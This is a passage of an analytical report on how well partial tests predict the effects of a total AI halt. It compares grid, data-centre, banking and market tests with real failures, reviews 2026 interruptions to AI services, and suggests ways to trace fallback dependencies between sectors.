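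Gao and colleagues find that if the analyst can rule out some possibilities in advance, a test can still separate those that remain. For example, they construct a test that reliably distinguishes no interference from interference that grows linearly with the share of treated neighbours, provided the experiment is large and nobody has too many neighbours.

Ruling out possibilities for an AI withdrawal would require knowledge from outside the rolling test. For example, purchasing records might show that most pharmacies have three wholesalers and can manage with any one of them. That would be a good reason to use a β of at least 3, even if a straight line had fitted the results of every small test.

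## What have partial tests of power grids, data centres and markets caught and missed?

Partial tests of power grids, data centres and markets have usually caught faults inside the part under test and missed faults in whatever the parts shared, such as a fuel supply or a network. The five cases here come from two power grids, a social media company, a bank and the US stock market. None involved withdrawing AI, but in each case an organisation tested part of a system, and the whole system later faced, or nearly faced, the condition the tests were preparing for. That makes it possible to compare the tests with what happened later, which nobody can yet do for AI.

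### Restarting the Texas grid

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start up. After a complete blackout, operators therefore depend on a few black start units, generators that can start without outside power. A black start unit sends power along an isolated stretch of the network to another generator, called the next-start unit, and the two then help to start more. Operators build small working islands this way and later join them.

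Nobody would black out Texas to see whether this works, so ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, relies largely on tests of single units. FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), a study by staff of the US energy regulator and the body that writes reliability standards for the grid, describes four of them:

| Test | How often | What the unit has to do |
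|---|---|---|
| Basic start | Every year | Start without support from the Texas grid |
| Line | Every three years | Energise enough of the network to reach the customers it would have to supply |
| Load | Every three years | Stay stable while supplying power to customers |
| Next-start | Every five years | Start the largest motor at the next power station and stay stable |

The next-start test comes closest to a real restart because it involves two power stations. But during all four tests the rest of the grid is running and gas is flowing through the pipelines. A unit can even pass the basic test by drawing its starting power from a neighbouring grid. That would work after a blackout confined to Texas, but not if the neighbouring grid had failed too.

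In February 2021 a winter storm nearly forced ERCOT to use its black start units. The US grid runs at 60 cycles a second, and the frequency falls when generators can't keep up with demand. At the worst point, shortly before 2 a.m. on February 15, it stayed below 59.4 in Texas for about four and a half minutes, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021). If it had stayed there for another four and a half minutes, the grid would have lost about 17,000 megawatts of generation, the report estimates, and might have blacked out completely.

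At about 1:45 that morning, four of the 28 black start units had broken down or failed to start, and two more were running below their full capacity. Together, the six accounted for 14% of the state's black start capacity. ERCOT prevented the blackout by cutting off customers, so nobody found out whether the remaining capacity could have restarted the grid. FERC and NERC judged that the missing units would have made it harder to restore power promptly.

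According to the same report, 82% of the 28 units broke down, lost capacity or failed to start at some point during the storm, which lasted from February 8 to 20. These problems did not all occur at once. A restart depends on how many units are available at one time, which this figure does not show.

Tests of single units can't reveal that number unless the units fail independently, and they don't. A freezing night makes a blackout more likely and also disables the units that are supposed to end it. If each of the 28 were out of action 5% of the time, independently of the others, six or more would be out together for about 20 hours a year, and those hours would be no more likely to fall on a freezing night than on a mild afternoon.

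All 28 units ran mainly on natural gas. Over the whole storm, fuel problems affected 39% of them, frozen equipment affected 18%, and 46% had at least one of the two. Mechanical and electrical faults accounted for about half of the capacity lost across all outages, so shared causes don't fully explain the losses, although the cold may have contributed to some of those faults.

### A simulation with the gas left on

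ERCOT also simulated a complete restart of its grid and confirmed that it had enough black start units. But FERC and NERC note in their 2023 study that the simulations assumed gas would keep reaching the black start and next-start units throughout the blackout.

That assumption leaves out the fact that the gas and power systems depend on each other. Power stations need gas, and companies usually can't produce, process or transport gas without electricity. Most gas production and processing plants in Texas take their power from the grid, and some gas companies told the study team that only a few of their sites had backup power. During the 2021 storm, the power cuts that saved the grid also shut down gas facilities that supplied power stations. The simulation therefore represented a total failure of one system while the other kept working, just as a sector test stops AI in one sector while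 it keeps running in the others.

The study found other dependencies that a test of a single generator would be unlikely to reveal. A power station may have a contract that guarantees its gas, but the online platforms for scheduling deliveries might be down in a blackout. When gas is short, the state's rules put homes ahead of all power stations, including the units needed to restart the grid and restore electricity to those homes. Several companies also said they didn't know whom to call in the gas industry during an emergency.

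Some black start units can burn oil if gas runs out. At the time of the study, ERCOT did not require their owners to show that the units could start on oil. One company's unit could start on oil only after running on gas for a few minutes, so it still needed gas. Another company's unit needed outside electricity to start, though it could get this from more than one grid.

A better partial test could have found both limitations by making each unit start on oil, without outside power, in freezing weather. One company already tested its unit on oil with all outside power removed. Another practised switching fuels monthly in winter and quarterly the rest of the year, and reported learning things it might otherwise have missed. FERC and NERC recommend starting tests entirely on the backup fuel, which is equivalent to a sealed test, and ERCOT planned to require tests of this kind.

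A test lasting an afternoon would still miss problems that take days to appear, such as backup fuel running out. Some stations keep enough oil for 72 to 96 hours at full output. One company needs between seven and 20 days to refill its tanks, and several burn oil faster than lorries can replace it.

No test of a single unit, however strict, would have shown that six were out at once. ERCOT could count the units that are out, without starting any, by checking the condition of all 28 at the same moment on the coldest nights of each winter. Investigators made such a count for 1:45 a.m., but only afterwards. Organisers of an AI test could similarly ask every hospital in the country, on the same Monday morning, how many people on shift could do the work by hand.

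Wider tests also have drawbacks. Black start and next-start units that are close together are the easiest pairs to test, but they may depend on the same gas pipeline, so organisers who chose them would be testing the pairs most exposed to a common cause of failure. Some tests would also require cutting off power to households. Owners volunteer their units for black start service, and fewer had applied over time, some staying away because of the extra obligations. Stricter tests could therefore give ERCOT better information about its black start units but leave it with fewer of them.

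Every year the power companies also practise a restart together on a simulator that uses the real layout of the Texas network. Gas companies had not taken part, although ERCOT planned to include them. In 2021 and 2022 some staff joined remotely because of COVID-19, and several companies thought this made the exercise more realistic, since staff would not all be in one room during a real blackout.

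The study relies on interviews and documents from nine companies, so one company's difficulty is weak evidence of how common that problem is. It also describes the rules two years after the storm, when owners had already made improvements. One owner had listed about 100 problems that its black start unit had during the February 2021 storm, and had changed its equipment and procedures to prevent them from recurring.

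### The Baltic states on their own

Lithuania's experience suggests that a partial test can predict success. Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia used to run their power grids in step with Russia's, which helped keep their frequency steady. They planned to join the continental European grid instead. In April 2023, Lithuania disconnected its grid from its neighbours' for several hours to test whether it could hold the frequency alone, and it succeeded. On February 8, 2025, all three countries left the Russian system together. They ran as an island until they joined the European grid the next day, and there were no blackouts during the switch.

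The earlier test left out Latvia and Estonia and took place in spring, while the real separation came in winter. In one respect, though, Lithuania's test was harder than the real event. A small grid is generally harder to keep steady than a large one, because losing a single power station removes a bigger share of the supply, and Latvia and Estonia could not help during the test but could in the real event. In most partial tests, by contrast, the parts left out can help during the test but not in the real event.

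The three countries had years to prepare for the test, installed equipment to stabilise the frequency and chose the day. A separation forced on them without warning would have been harder, and we can't tell from one success how it would have gone.

The case still raises the question, for anyone planning an AI withdrawal, of whether the region under test is worse off alone than it would be in a total halt. It might be for a few kinds of work. For example, a freight company that returns to paper while its customers still use automated ordering has to run two systems at once, whereas in a total halt everyone would use paper. If the company can run both, it can probably handle the paperwork in a total halt too, though perhaps not the extra demand for drivers.

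### Facebook's missing backbone

Facebook had long prepared for large failures by running "storm drills", in which engineers took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline and watched how the other systems performed. After its outage of October 4, 2021, Facebook (2021) acknowledged that no drill had simulated the loss of its global backbone, the network that connects its data centres.

During routine maintenance that day, engineers ran a command that disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook had an audit tool to block such commands, but the tool had a bug. Communications of the ACM quoted Johnny Young, a cybersecurity expert formerly at IBM, who found it alarming that an audit tool could be a single point of failure. The services were down for about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a talk by a Meta engineer (Richard, 2022).

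A rule that protects Facebook from local faults made this failure worse. Facebook's address servers give other computers the addresses of its sites. If a server can't reach the data centres, it stops advertising itself to the internet, because the likely cause is a bad local connection. Users' requests then go to an address server elsewhere. When the backbone went down, the servers at every location applied the rule at the same time, so nobody could reach them even though they were still working.

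In a drill that took one region offline, the same rule would have appeared to work, because other locations would have taken over. Engineers could have repeated the drill in every region without seeing the problem, because the backbone belonged to no region and would have stayed up each time.

The outage also disabled internal tools that engineers normally used to diagnose and repair faults. A regional drill would not have shown how much slower repairs would be without them, because the people running the drill would still have had a working network.

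The drills do seem to have helped with the recovery. Switching everything back on at once could have put everything from electrical systems to caches (stores of frequently used data) at risk. Engineers had practised raising the load gradually after a drill, and Facebook credits this experience with a fairly quick restart and no further systemwide failures. In the AWS outage of October 2025, by contrast, engineers had no established procedure for the part of the recovery that stalled. Facebook is judging its own preparations, and there is no similar outage without drills for comparison. Still, it's plausible that the skill carried over, because restarting one region involves much of the same work as restarting all of them.

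Facebook said it would look for ways to simulate the loss of the backbone. A live test would have stopped its services for everyone, which is what the drill is meant to prevent. But engineers could have practised repairing a small, deliberate fault without their usual tools. They would probably have learned how long it takes to get into a locked building when the network that controls the doors is down, though they would not have found the bug in the audit tool.

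Organisers of an AI withdrawal could copy that exercise. If the regional emergency office uses AI to summarise reports and assign crews, it should lose AI along with everyone else. Otherwise the test would measure how well a province copes without AI while the people running the response still have it.

### Nine rehearsals at TSB

TSB, a British bank, moved its five million customers' accounts to a new computer platform over the weekend of April 20 to 22, 2018, after years of preparation. TSB (2019), a statement issued with an independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May, lists nine successful rehearsals and earlier transitions, and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. The bank had moved cash machines, card payments, mortgages and the mobile app first, and the board took their good performance as a sign that the rest would work.

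Every account arrived with the correct balance, but many customers could not access their money. The UK's banking supervisor, the PRA, lists failures in online, mobile and telephone banking and in branch technology, along with some problems with payments and debit cards.

TSB's new platform ran in two data centres that were supposed to be identical, but some of their settings differed and none of the rehearsals revealed it. Finextra's *TSB and Banco Sabadell slammed in meltdown post-mortem* reports that SABIS, the parent group's technology company, which built the platform, had recommended testing only one of the centres to avoid interrupting the cash machines. Nobody had tested the platform under a heavy load with both centres active, which is how it would have to work once customers arrived.

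The stages that had already succeeded were part of the reason. Tech Monitor quotes the Slaughter and May report as saying that TSB and SABIS had no separate environment for performance tests, so they used the live platform. That platform already supported customer services, and the need to protect them limited what could be tested. Each successful stage gave the board more confidence and made a demanding test harder to run. A rolling AI test could have the same difficulty. If the first provinces stayed without AI while others joined, organisers would have good reason to avoid anything that might overload the provinces already working by hand.

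The pilot was also much smaller than the real event, with roughly one bank employee taking part for every 3,000 customers. A test on that scale can show whether someone can log in and make a payment, but not what happens when hundreds of thousands of people try to do so on a Monday morning, or when they all get an error message and try again.

Customers who couldn't use the website or the app then telephoned the bank or went to a branch, and neither the call centre nor the branches could handle so many people. Each service was, in effect, the fallback for the others. If a test had closed the website to a few thousand customers, the call centre would probably have coped well, much like a single region in the lending example.

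Those involved disagree about who was to blame. The Slaughter and May report criticised the board for not raising "common sense challenges". The board rejected parts of the report, emphasising the mismatch between the data centres, problems with coding and capacity, and the assurances it had received from executives and suppliers. BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* quotes Paul Pester, then chief executive, as saying that if the findings were right, SABIS had "rolled the dice" and withheld from him and the board the decision to test one centre.

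There is more agreement that the tests fell short. On April 29, while customers were still locked out, a preliminary report by IBM specialists whom TSB had called in suggested that the bank might not have tested enough. The report, described in Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration*, also noted that the bank had lacked a test environment with both data centres active.

A better partial test would have helped more clearly here than in the other four cases. TSB could have tested the second data centre and then both together. Comparing the two centres' settings line by line might have exposed the mismatch without interrupting any cash machines. These checks would not have fixed every fault, and the branches could still have been short of staff. But the checks would have cost little compared with a failure that affected customers through the spring and summer.

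If Pester is right, the board also had the wrong kind of summary, because it knew how many rehearsals had succeeded but not that all the performance tests had used one data centre. A government deciding whether its country could cope with a total AI halt might similarly receive a long list of provinces that passed, without being told that the national payment system had stayed on throughout.

### Stock exchanges during Hurricane Sandy

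US stock exchanges decided to stay closed on October 29 and 30, 2012, because of Hurricane Sandy, even though they had backup plans. The New York Stock Exchange at first intended to close its trading floor and continue electronically. It had tested this arrangement, but trading firms were uneasy about relying on it at short notice, and many of their staff would have had to travel through a dangerous storm.

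The exchange never used its backup, so we don't know whether it would have worked. Closing might have been the right decision even with a perfect backup, since nobody wanted clerks crossing a flooded city. But the case shows that an exchange can test its own equipment successfully and still be unable to use it, because the firms that place orders for buyers and sellers also have to be able to connect, check prices and settle trades through the same backup.

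The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, responded to this weakness in Regulation SCI, a set of rules for the technology of exchanges and other central market institutions that it adopted in November 2014. Under Rule 1004, each institution has to do three things:

- decide which member firms it would need to keep trading fair and orderly if it switched to its backup;
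- require those firms to take part in tests of the backup at least once a year;
- coordinate these tests with the other institutions, across the industry or a sector of it.

The SEC reasoned that a backup is of little use unless enough firms can trade through it. Coordination matters because firms deal on several exchanges at once. A firm might easily manage one exchange switching to its backup, but struggle if five switched on the same morning and all needed the same few technicians.

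This is a useful precedent for AI tests, because the law requires organisations to test a link between them as well as their own systems. It also keeps the test manageable, because an exchange has to involve only the firms without which the market could not function properly. A regional AI test could apply the same principle by including the two wholesalers that supply most of the pharmacies, even if both are outside the region.

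A coordinated test before Sandy might have removed one reason for closing the markets, the firms' doubts about the backup, but staff would still have been in danger. Scheduled tests also take place on days when trains run and offices have power, and firms know the date in advance, so they can make sure their most experienced people are at work. An annual test under Rule 1004 therefore includes a combination of organisations that earlier tests left out, but it doesn't reproduce the storm conditions in which they would need the backup.

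### Why the tests missed these problems

The failures and near-failures fall into three groups, although some cases belong in more than one:

| What the tests missed | Where it happened | What might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Untested combinations, in which parts had worked separately but not together | Gas and electricity in Texas; TSB's two data centres; exchanges and trading firms | A joint test of the parts that have to work together |
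| Common causes | Cold and gas shortages in Texas; the loss of Facebook's backbone | A list of what every part relies on, and a test without it |
| Unrepresentative parts, which differed from the rest or faced easier conditions | TSB's tested data centre and its staff pilot; Texas units that started on gas but not on oil | Tests of the parts most likely to fail, under realistic demand |

A smaller test can sometimes reveal more than a larger one. Starting one Texas generator on oil reveals more about a winter blackout than energising a long stretch of the network. TSB could have found the mismatch by examining a second data centre, without adding any customers to its pilot. Of these failures, only Facebook's would have required a near-complete shutdown to reproduce in a live system.

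To test parts in combination, the organisers first have to know which ones depend on each other. Even that may not be enough. The Texas companies knew that power stations burn gas and that gas plants use electricity, yet the simulation still left the gas on. This was because the gas industry had different regulators, its companies were reluctant to share commercial data, and nobody was responsible for a joint plan. An AI test that covered both hospitals and banks would probably face the same obstacles.

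These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often partial tests mislead, because investigators write reports about failures much more often than about successes. FERC and NERC studied the black start units because Texas had nearly lost its grid, and TSB's directors commissioned a review because customers had been locked out. If the weekend in April 2018 had gone smoothly, the public might never have learned that engineers had tested only one data centre.

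Selective reporting can greatly distort the record. Suppose 100 organisations pass a partial test and then face the real event, and 90 cope while ten fail. If investigators report every failure but only one success in 30, readers will find ten failures and three successes. They might conclude that less than a quarter of organisations that pass a partial test cope with the real event, when 90% did.

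The record also leaves out much of what partial tests catch. When a test reveals a broken valve and someone replaces it, the later emergency passes without incident and no one writes about the valve. The Baltic separation is an exception because journalists would have covered an international event like that whatever happened. Nuclear emergency exercises are another because US regulators evaluate them routinely, not only after an accident.

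To estimate how often partial tests catch or miss failures, someone would have to list the tests before anyone knew how the full event would turn out, then follow up all of them, including the ones where nothing happened. Organisers of AI tests could start such a list with the first test, recording for each one the result they expected in a total halt and everything they left switched on.

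## What have real interruptions of AI services shown?

Real interruptions of AI services have shown that some users can move to another model within days, but they have revealed very little about how those users would manage without any model. An outage or a government order can cut off thousands of people from a service without warning, which makes it an unplanned partial test. It is more realistic than a scheduled drill in one respect, because nobody can put their best staff on duty in advance. But when the US government forced two such interruptions in 2026, plenty of other AI stayed available.

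### Two models withdrawn on a Friday evening

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos was limited to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive that immediately barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

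The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, almost 19 days after the order. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos earlier, after an approval on June 26. Fable came back with a stricter filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

The speed of the withdrawal was probably its most realistic feature. An Indian software executive quoted in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* said the technology had disappeared "inside ninety minutes". A company that had arranged access to the model through two clouds would have lost both for the same reason. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, and Anthropic later had to restore Fable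 on the Google and Microsoft clouds too.

All of Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors stayed on. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but few could have come to depend on it in three days. Gartner's *First Take* predicted limited immediate impact for that reason. Forrester's *Total Recall* likewise said that most companies had not yet meaningfully built Fable into their products. Both are early assessments by advisory firms, and neither counts affected users.

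Some companies may have depended on Fable without choosing to. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that software can adopt the newest model automatically. If a programmer had set a payroll tool months earlier to use "the latest model", the tool could have switched to Fable on Tuesday and lost access to it on Friday, with no change to its code.

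### Where the traffic went

Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies, gives some idea of who switched. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) groups this traffic by company and gives the totals in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

| Week in June 2026 | Total tokens | Anthropic's share | GLM's share | MiniMax's share |
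|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 0% | 12.0% |
| 9–15 (Fable released, then suspended) | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 0% | 15.6% |
| 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% | 11.6% |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% | 11.3% |

The blog post concludes that GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the share that Anthropic lost, but the launch of GLM-5.2 would probably have attracted many of these users even if Fable had stayed available. On Monday, June 15, the first working day after the suspension, the existing model GLM-5.1 handled about 50 billion tokens, fewer than its usual 63 billion. Its traffic jumped to 231 billion the next day, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 at a tenth of Fable's price.

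Anthropic's loss is also hard to distinguish from ordinary movement in this market. Its share fell by 3.1 percentage points between the second and fourth weeks, but the share of MiniMax, another AI company that faced no order, fell by 4.3 points. Fable's release had also inflated Anthropic's figures for the second week. In the fourth week, Anthropic still handled over a fifth more tokens than in the first week, before Fable's release.

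(The zeros for GLM are misleading. They seem to leave out GLM-5.1, which had nearly 2% of the traffic in early June.)

Total use of AI on OpenRouter rose by about a tenth in the week after the suspension, so the episode shows little about how people would manage without AI, even those who had used Fable heavily. OpenRouter's customers can also switch more easily than most, since one account gives them access to hundreds of models. And more tokens don't necessarily mean more work. In a comparison that the blog post mentions, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000, so switching from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 could more than double the tokens used for the same task.

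Some users may not have come back. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI, argued on July 12 that OpenAI was winning users simply because people were unsure whether they would keep access to Fable. But OpenAI had also just relaxed its usage limits, which gave people another reason to switch.

### Whether displaced users overload other services

Users who lose one AI service can overload the ones they switch to, much as patients diverted from the attacked San Diego hospitals crowded nearby emergency departments. Suppose one provider handles 60 of every 100 requests and two rivals handle 20 each. If the first fails and half its users switch, split equally between the rivals, each rival's load rises from 20 to 35. If each can handle only 30, both are overloaded. Software that reroutes requests automatically could cause this within seconds.

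Opus 4.8 was the obvious refuge for Fable users in June 2026, and it did have problems during the suspension:

- On June 16 about 10% of requests to it failed over roughly two hours, according to a copy of Anthropic's status report in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4692* (2026). For the first 37 minutes the fault also affected Anthropic's other Opus and Sonnet models.
- It failed more often than usual for another 42 minutes that night, as Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records.
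- On June 23 errors rose across several Claude models. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not published a root cause.

Anthropic's status reports don't show whether displaced Fable users overloaded Opus, because they don't include how many requests came from accounts that had recently used Fable. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes a similar 43-minute problem on June 6, three days before Fable was released, so a problem like this can occur without displaced Fable users.

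Overload among rivals matters a lot when planning for one provider's failure. In a total halt, there would be no rivals to overload, and people would turn to telephone lines, shop counters and colleagues. An outage could reveal something about this shift if clinics and call centres recorded how many extra people contacted them and how soon.

### The order to drop Claude

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Most agencies had to stop at once, but the Pentagon got six months because the technology was already built into military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. GSA, which buys goods and services for the government, removed Anthropic from its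 purchasing schedule the same day.

The order resembled a provider test confined to one sector. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* collected the first responses, and other outlets added details:

| Agency | What it used Claude for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding by roughly 100 engineers | Moved to tools from OpenAI and Google |
| State Department | An internal chatbot with thousands of users | Moved to an older OpenAI model |
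| Health and Human Services | Access across the department | Sent staff to ChatGPT and Gemini |
| Office of Personnel Management | An early trial in drafting and summarising | Stopped, and expected no effect on its work |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and another it planned | Was reviewing its AI; alternatives unclear |

A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that the move had "proceeded easily". That may be true, since programmers had several good alternatives. But an agency carrying out a presidential order has little reason to report difficulties, and he gave no figures for the work done before and after the move. The personnel office also had little trouble, in its case because almost nothing depended on its trial.

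The State Department's switch shows that moving to another provider can hide a loss. Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department's chatbot went from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. Staff use the chatbot to summarise, draft and translate, but it isn't known whether their work became slower or worse. A person familiar with the system told FedScoop that the order showed the department had been right to build the chatbot around several models.

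On March 26 a federal court in California paused the order, and GSA restored Anthropic's products to their earlier status. Agencies that had changed models could therefore change back after about four weeks. Counting how many did would help show whether they had found the substitutes good enough.

### How long the Pentagon took

The Pentagon depended on Claude more heavily and took far longer to leave. Until shortly before the order, Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified work. A Pentagon official quoted by Fortune (2026) described the leadership's alarm at being "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". The leadership discovered this during a contract dispute, but could have learned it from an inventory.

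Estimates of the time needed to replace Claude ranged from minutes to 18 months, depending on the step measured. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that changing the model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), the head of a government contractor said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. A single "time to switch" therefore means little without a defined start and end.

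In September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's products, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It confirmed in October that it had stopped using them, more than seven months after the order to stop and over a month past its own deadline. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had used Claude for intelligence analysis and operations against Iran until about a week earlier (reprinted in Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). Claude was part of Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which would have made it hard to remove quickly, said Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

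Technical difficulty may explain only part of the delay. The Pentagon was fighting a war, and Anthropic was challenging its exclusion in court. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the final announcement came after an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on September 25. An organisation under less pressure to keep the old model, or with less hope of getting it back, might have stopped using it sooner.

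The long transition also let analysts keep using Claude while engineers prepared its replacement. The Pentagon therefore learned how long it takes to replace one AI with another, but little about doing the analysis by hand. If Claude had disappeared from classified networks on February 27, before anyone had approved an alternative, the first few weeks would have been much closer to a total halt.

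### Losing one model and losing all AI

Economists call an interruption a natural experiment if it cuts off some users but not similar ones, and no researcher arranged it. They can then compare how output changed in the two groups. If coders who lose a model finish 10% fewer tasks, while similar coders who keep it finish 2% more, the estimated effect of losing the model is a fall of about 12 percentage points.

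The June suspension could have produced such a comparison if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, because American employees would have kept Fable while foreign colleagues in the same offices lost it. Instead, everyone lost access, which left no comparison group. The staggered return of Mythos might also allow a comparison, but the government approved which organisations got it back first, and those may have differed from the rest.

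Even a perfect comparison would have measured the loss from switching to an older model, not the loss from a total halt. Suppose an office completes 140 tasks a day with the newest model, 130 with an older one and 100 by hand. When the newest model disappears, the office switches to the older one and loses 7% of its output. In a total halt it would lose 29%. The first loss can't be used to estimate the second, because it depends only on how much better the newest model is than the older one. The second loss would be larger if staff had forgotten how to do the work by hand.

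During a real interruption, users can switch to another provider, an older model or one that runs on their own computers. Forrester recommends that companies explore running models locally, which would help protect them against another directive. In a total halt, people could only do the work without AI or wait.

Changing models may not work for every process, even in an ordinary suspension. Gartner points out that some processes need the abilities of the most advanced models and may have to "fail back" to humans when such a model disappears. Companies with such processes would have had to use a real fallback in June. A few careful accounts from them would probably reveal more about a total halt than the traffic of everyone who changed models.

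### When people simply wait

Another problem with short outages is that many users just wait for the service to return. The Claude faults in June 2026 for which Anthropic recorded a duration lasted between 42 minutes and about two hours, short enough for users to fill the time with meetings or lunch.

Suppose an insurance office processes ten claims an hour over an eight-hour day, and its AI fails for two hours. One team waits, then stays late and finishes all 80 claims. Another team processes four claims an hour by hand during the outage and goes home on time with 68 done. The daily totals suggest that the outage hurt only the second team, but that is the team that has shown it can work without AI.

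Over 15 working days without AI, the first team would build up a backlog of 1,200 claims if it kept waiting, and the second would build up 720 if it kept up its pace. The office couldn't work out either figure from the day of the outage, and staff couldn't keep staying late for three weeks. Hourly records would show the pause but exaggerate the harm, because they would count postponed claims as lost. To measure how well the teams coped, the office would have to record how and when it completed each claim, including those it finished after the AI returned.

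### Dependencies that interruptions expose

Interruptions are better at revealing who depends on what. After the February order, FedScoop reviewed 20 agencies' published lists of their AI uses for 2025. About half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The true number was almost certainly higher, because the lists left out defence, national security and most research, and often didn't name the model. The Treasury's list did not mention Claude, though about 100 of its engineers were using it.

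The Department of Veterans Affairs depended on Claude through several layers. Its cybersecurity centre used an Andesite AI product that ran on an AWS service, which supplied Claude. An administrator who searched the department's contracts for "Anthropic" could easily have missed this dependency. Health and Human Services responded to the order by telling its technology chiefs to map such dependencies and identify alternatives before changing anything.

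Automatic rerouting can hide these dependencies again. If a supplier's software switches to another model as soon as Claude fails, its customers notice nothing and no one lists the dependence on AI. Successful switches are therefore worth recording as carefully as breakdowns.

### Records for the next interruption

The events of 2026 left little evidence about how trouble spread between sectors. Nobody appears to have published how many late payments, cancelled appointments or missed deliveries followed them. The next interruption could supply much more if the people involved kept a few records, starting before it happens so that there is a normal week to compare it with:

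| Record | Who could keep it | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from each account to each model, by the hour | AI providers and services like OpenRouter | How many users switch, and whether they overload the substitute |
| Every automatic change of model | Software suppliers | Hidden dependencies |
| When the AI stopped, when a substitute was working and when output was back to normal | Organisations that use AI | Time to switch, step by step |
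| Work done with other AI, done by hand, postponed or abandoned | The same organisations | How much of the apparent coping happened without AI |
| Late or missing deliveries and services, with the supplier's explanation | Customers in other sectors | The spread of failures between sectors |

The last record is the hardest to keep, because a pharmacy whose order arrives late may never learn that its wholesaler had lost access to an AI model. Wholesalers that knew the reason could include it in the delay notice. Researchers could then count the failures caused by earlier ones, as they do for power line failures.

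Providers may be reluctant to release their request data because it is commercially valuable and could identify customers. Hourly totals would be enough to detect an overload, and a provider could itself calculate how many requests came from displaced users. The most useful first step for organisations that use AI would be to record which staff had no permitted substitute. During an outage, a contractor restricted to one approved model is in much the same position as everyone would be in a total halt, except that the contractor's suppliers still have AI.

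## How can a partial test be designed to strain the links between sectors?

Organisers can strain the links between sectors by withdrawing AI from several sectors at once and removing the outside help that would also be missing in a total halt. To choose the sectors well, they need to find out what each fallback depends on. Software engineers have useful methods for this, because they often need to know how a large system behaves when many parts fail but can't switch off a service people are using.

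### Tracing what each fallback needs

A pharmacy that loses its AI ordering software might phone its orders to a wholesaler instead. This fallback needs a working phone line, someone at the wholesaler to answer, a driver to deliver the medicines and a way to pay. Any of these could fail if the organisation that provides it has lost AI too.

Meta, which owns Facebook, uses a tool called BellJar to find out which outside services its systems need in order to restart (Meta, 2022). BellJar gives engineers a set of machines cut off from the company's other systems. The engineers list the services they think their system needs, and BellJar allows access to only those services while they test whether the system restarts. Teams begin with every service available and shorten the list until they reach the minimum, and many discover dependencies they didn't know about.

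If engineers ask what a system needs, they get one list, which they can check with one test. They could instead take services away and see what breaks, but with thousands of possible dependencies, they could never try every combination.

Each team lists only its direct needs, and Meta joins the lists into a map. Organisers of an AI test could ask every important organisation what it would need to work for a week without AI, then join the answers in the same way. Here is an invented example:

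| Fallback | What it needs directly |
|---|---|
| The pharmacy orders by telephone | Phone network, wholesaler's staff, delivery drivers |
| The phone company sends out repair crews by hand | Fuel for its vans, staff who know the network |
| The fuel depot takes orders by hand | Phone network, a way to check payment |
| The bank checks payments by hand | Phone network, trained clerks |

The phone company needs fuel, and the fuel depot needs the phone network to take orders for it. Either can help the other restart if only one stops, but not if both do. Testing one sector at a time would miss this loop, though comparing lists of what each one needs would reveal it. A radio or a few days' fuel at the phone company might be enough to break it.

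*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop at Meta, where a scheduler, which starts and stops other programs, relied on a database that it also managed. A faulty update made the scheduler stop the database, which stopped the scheduler, so engineers couldn't undo the update in the usual way. They had to start a replacement by hand with BellJar's recovery tools. The fault reached only one data centre because Meta had introduced the update in stages. The software company Atlassian also traced its dependencies and removed hundreds of critical risks from its platform.

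People can also be part of a dependency loop. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes Google's annual disaster tests, one of which simulated an earthquake that cut off the company's headquarters. A system for approving internal requests moved to another site, but everyone who could give the critical approvals was at headquarters, and only those people could name someone else to do it.

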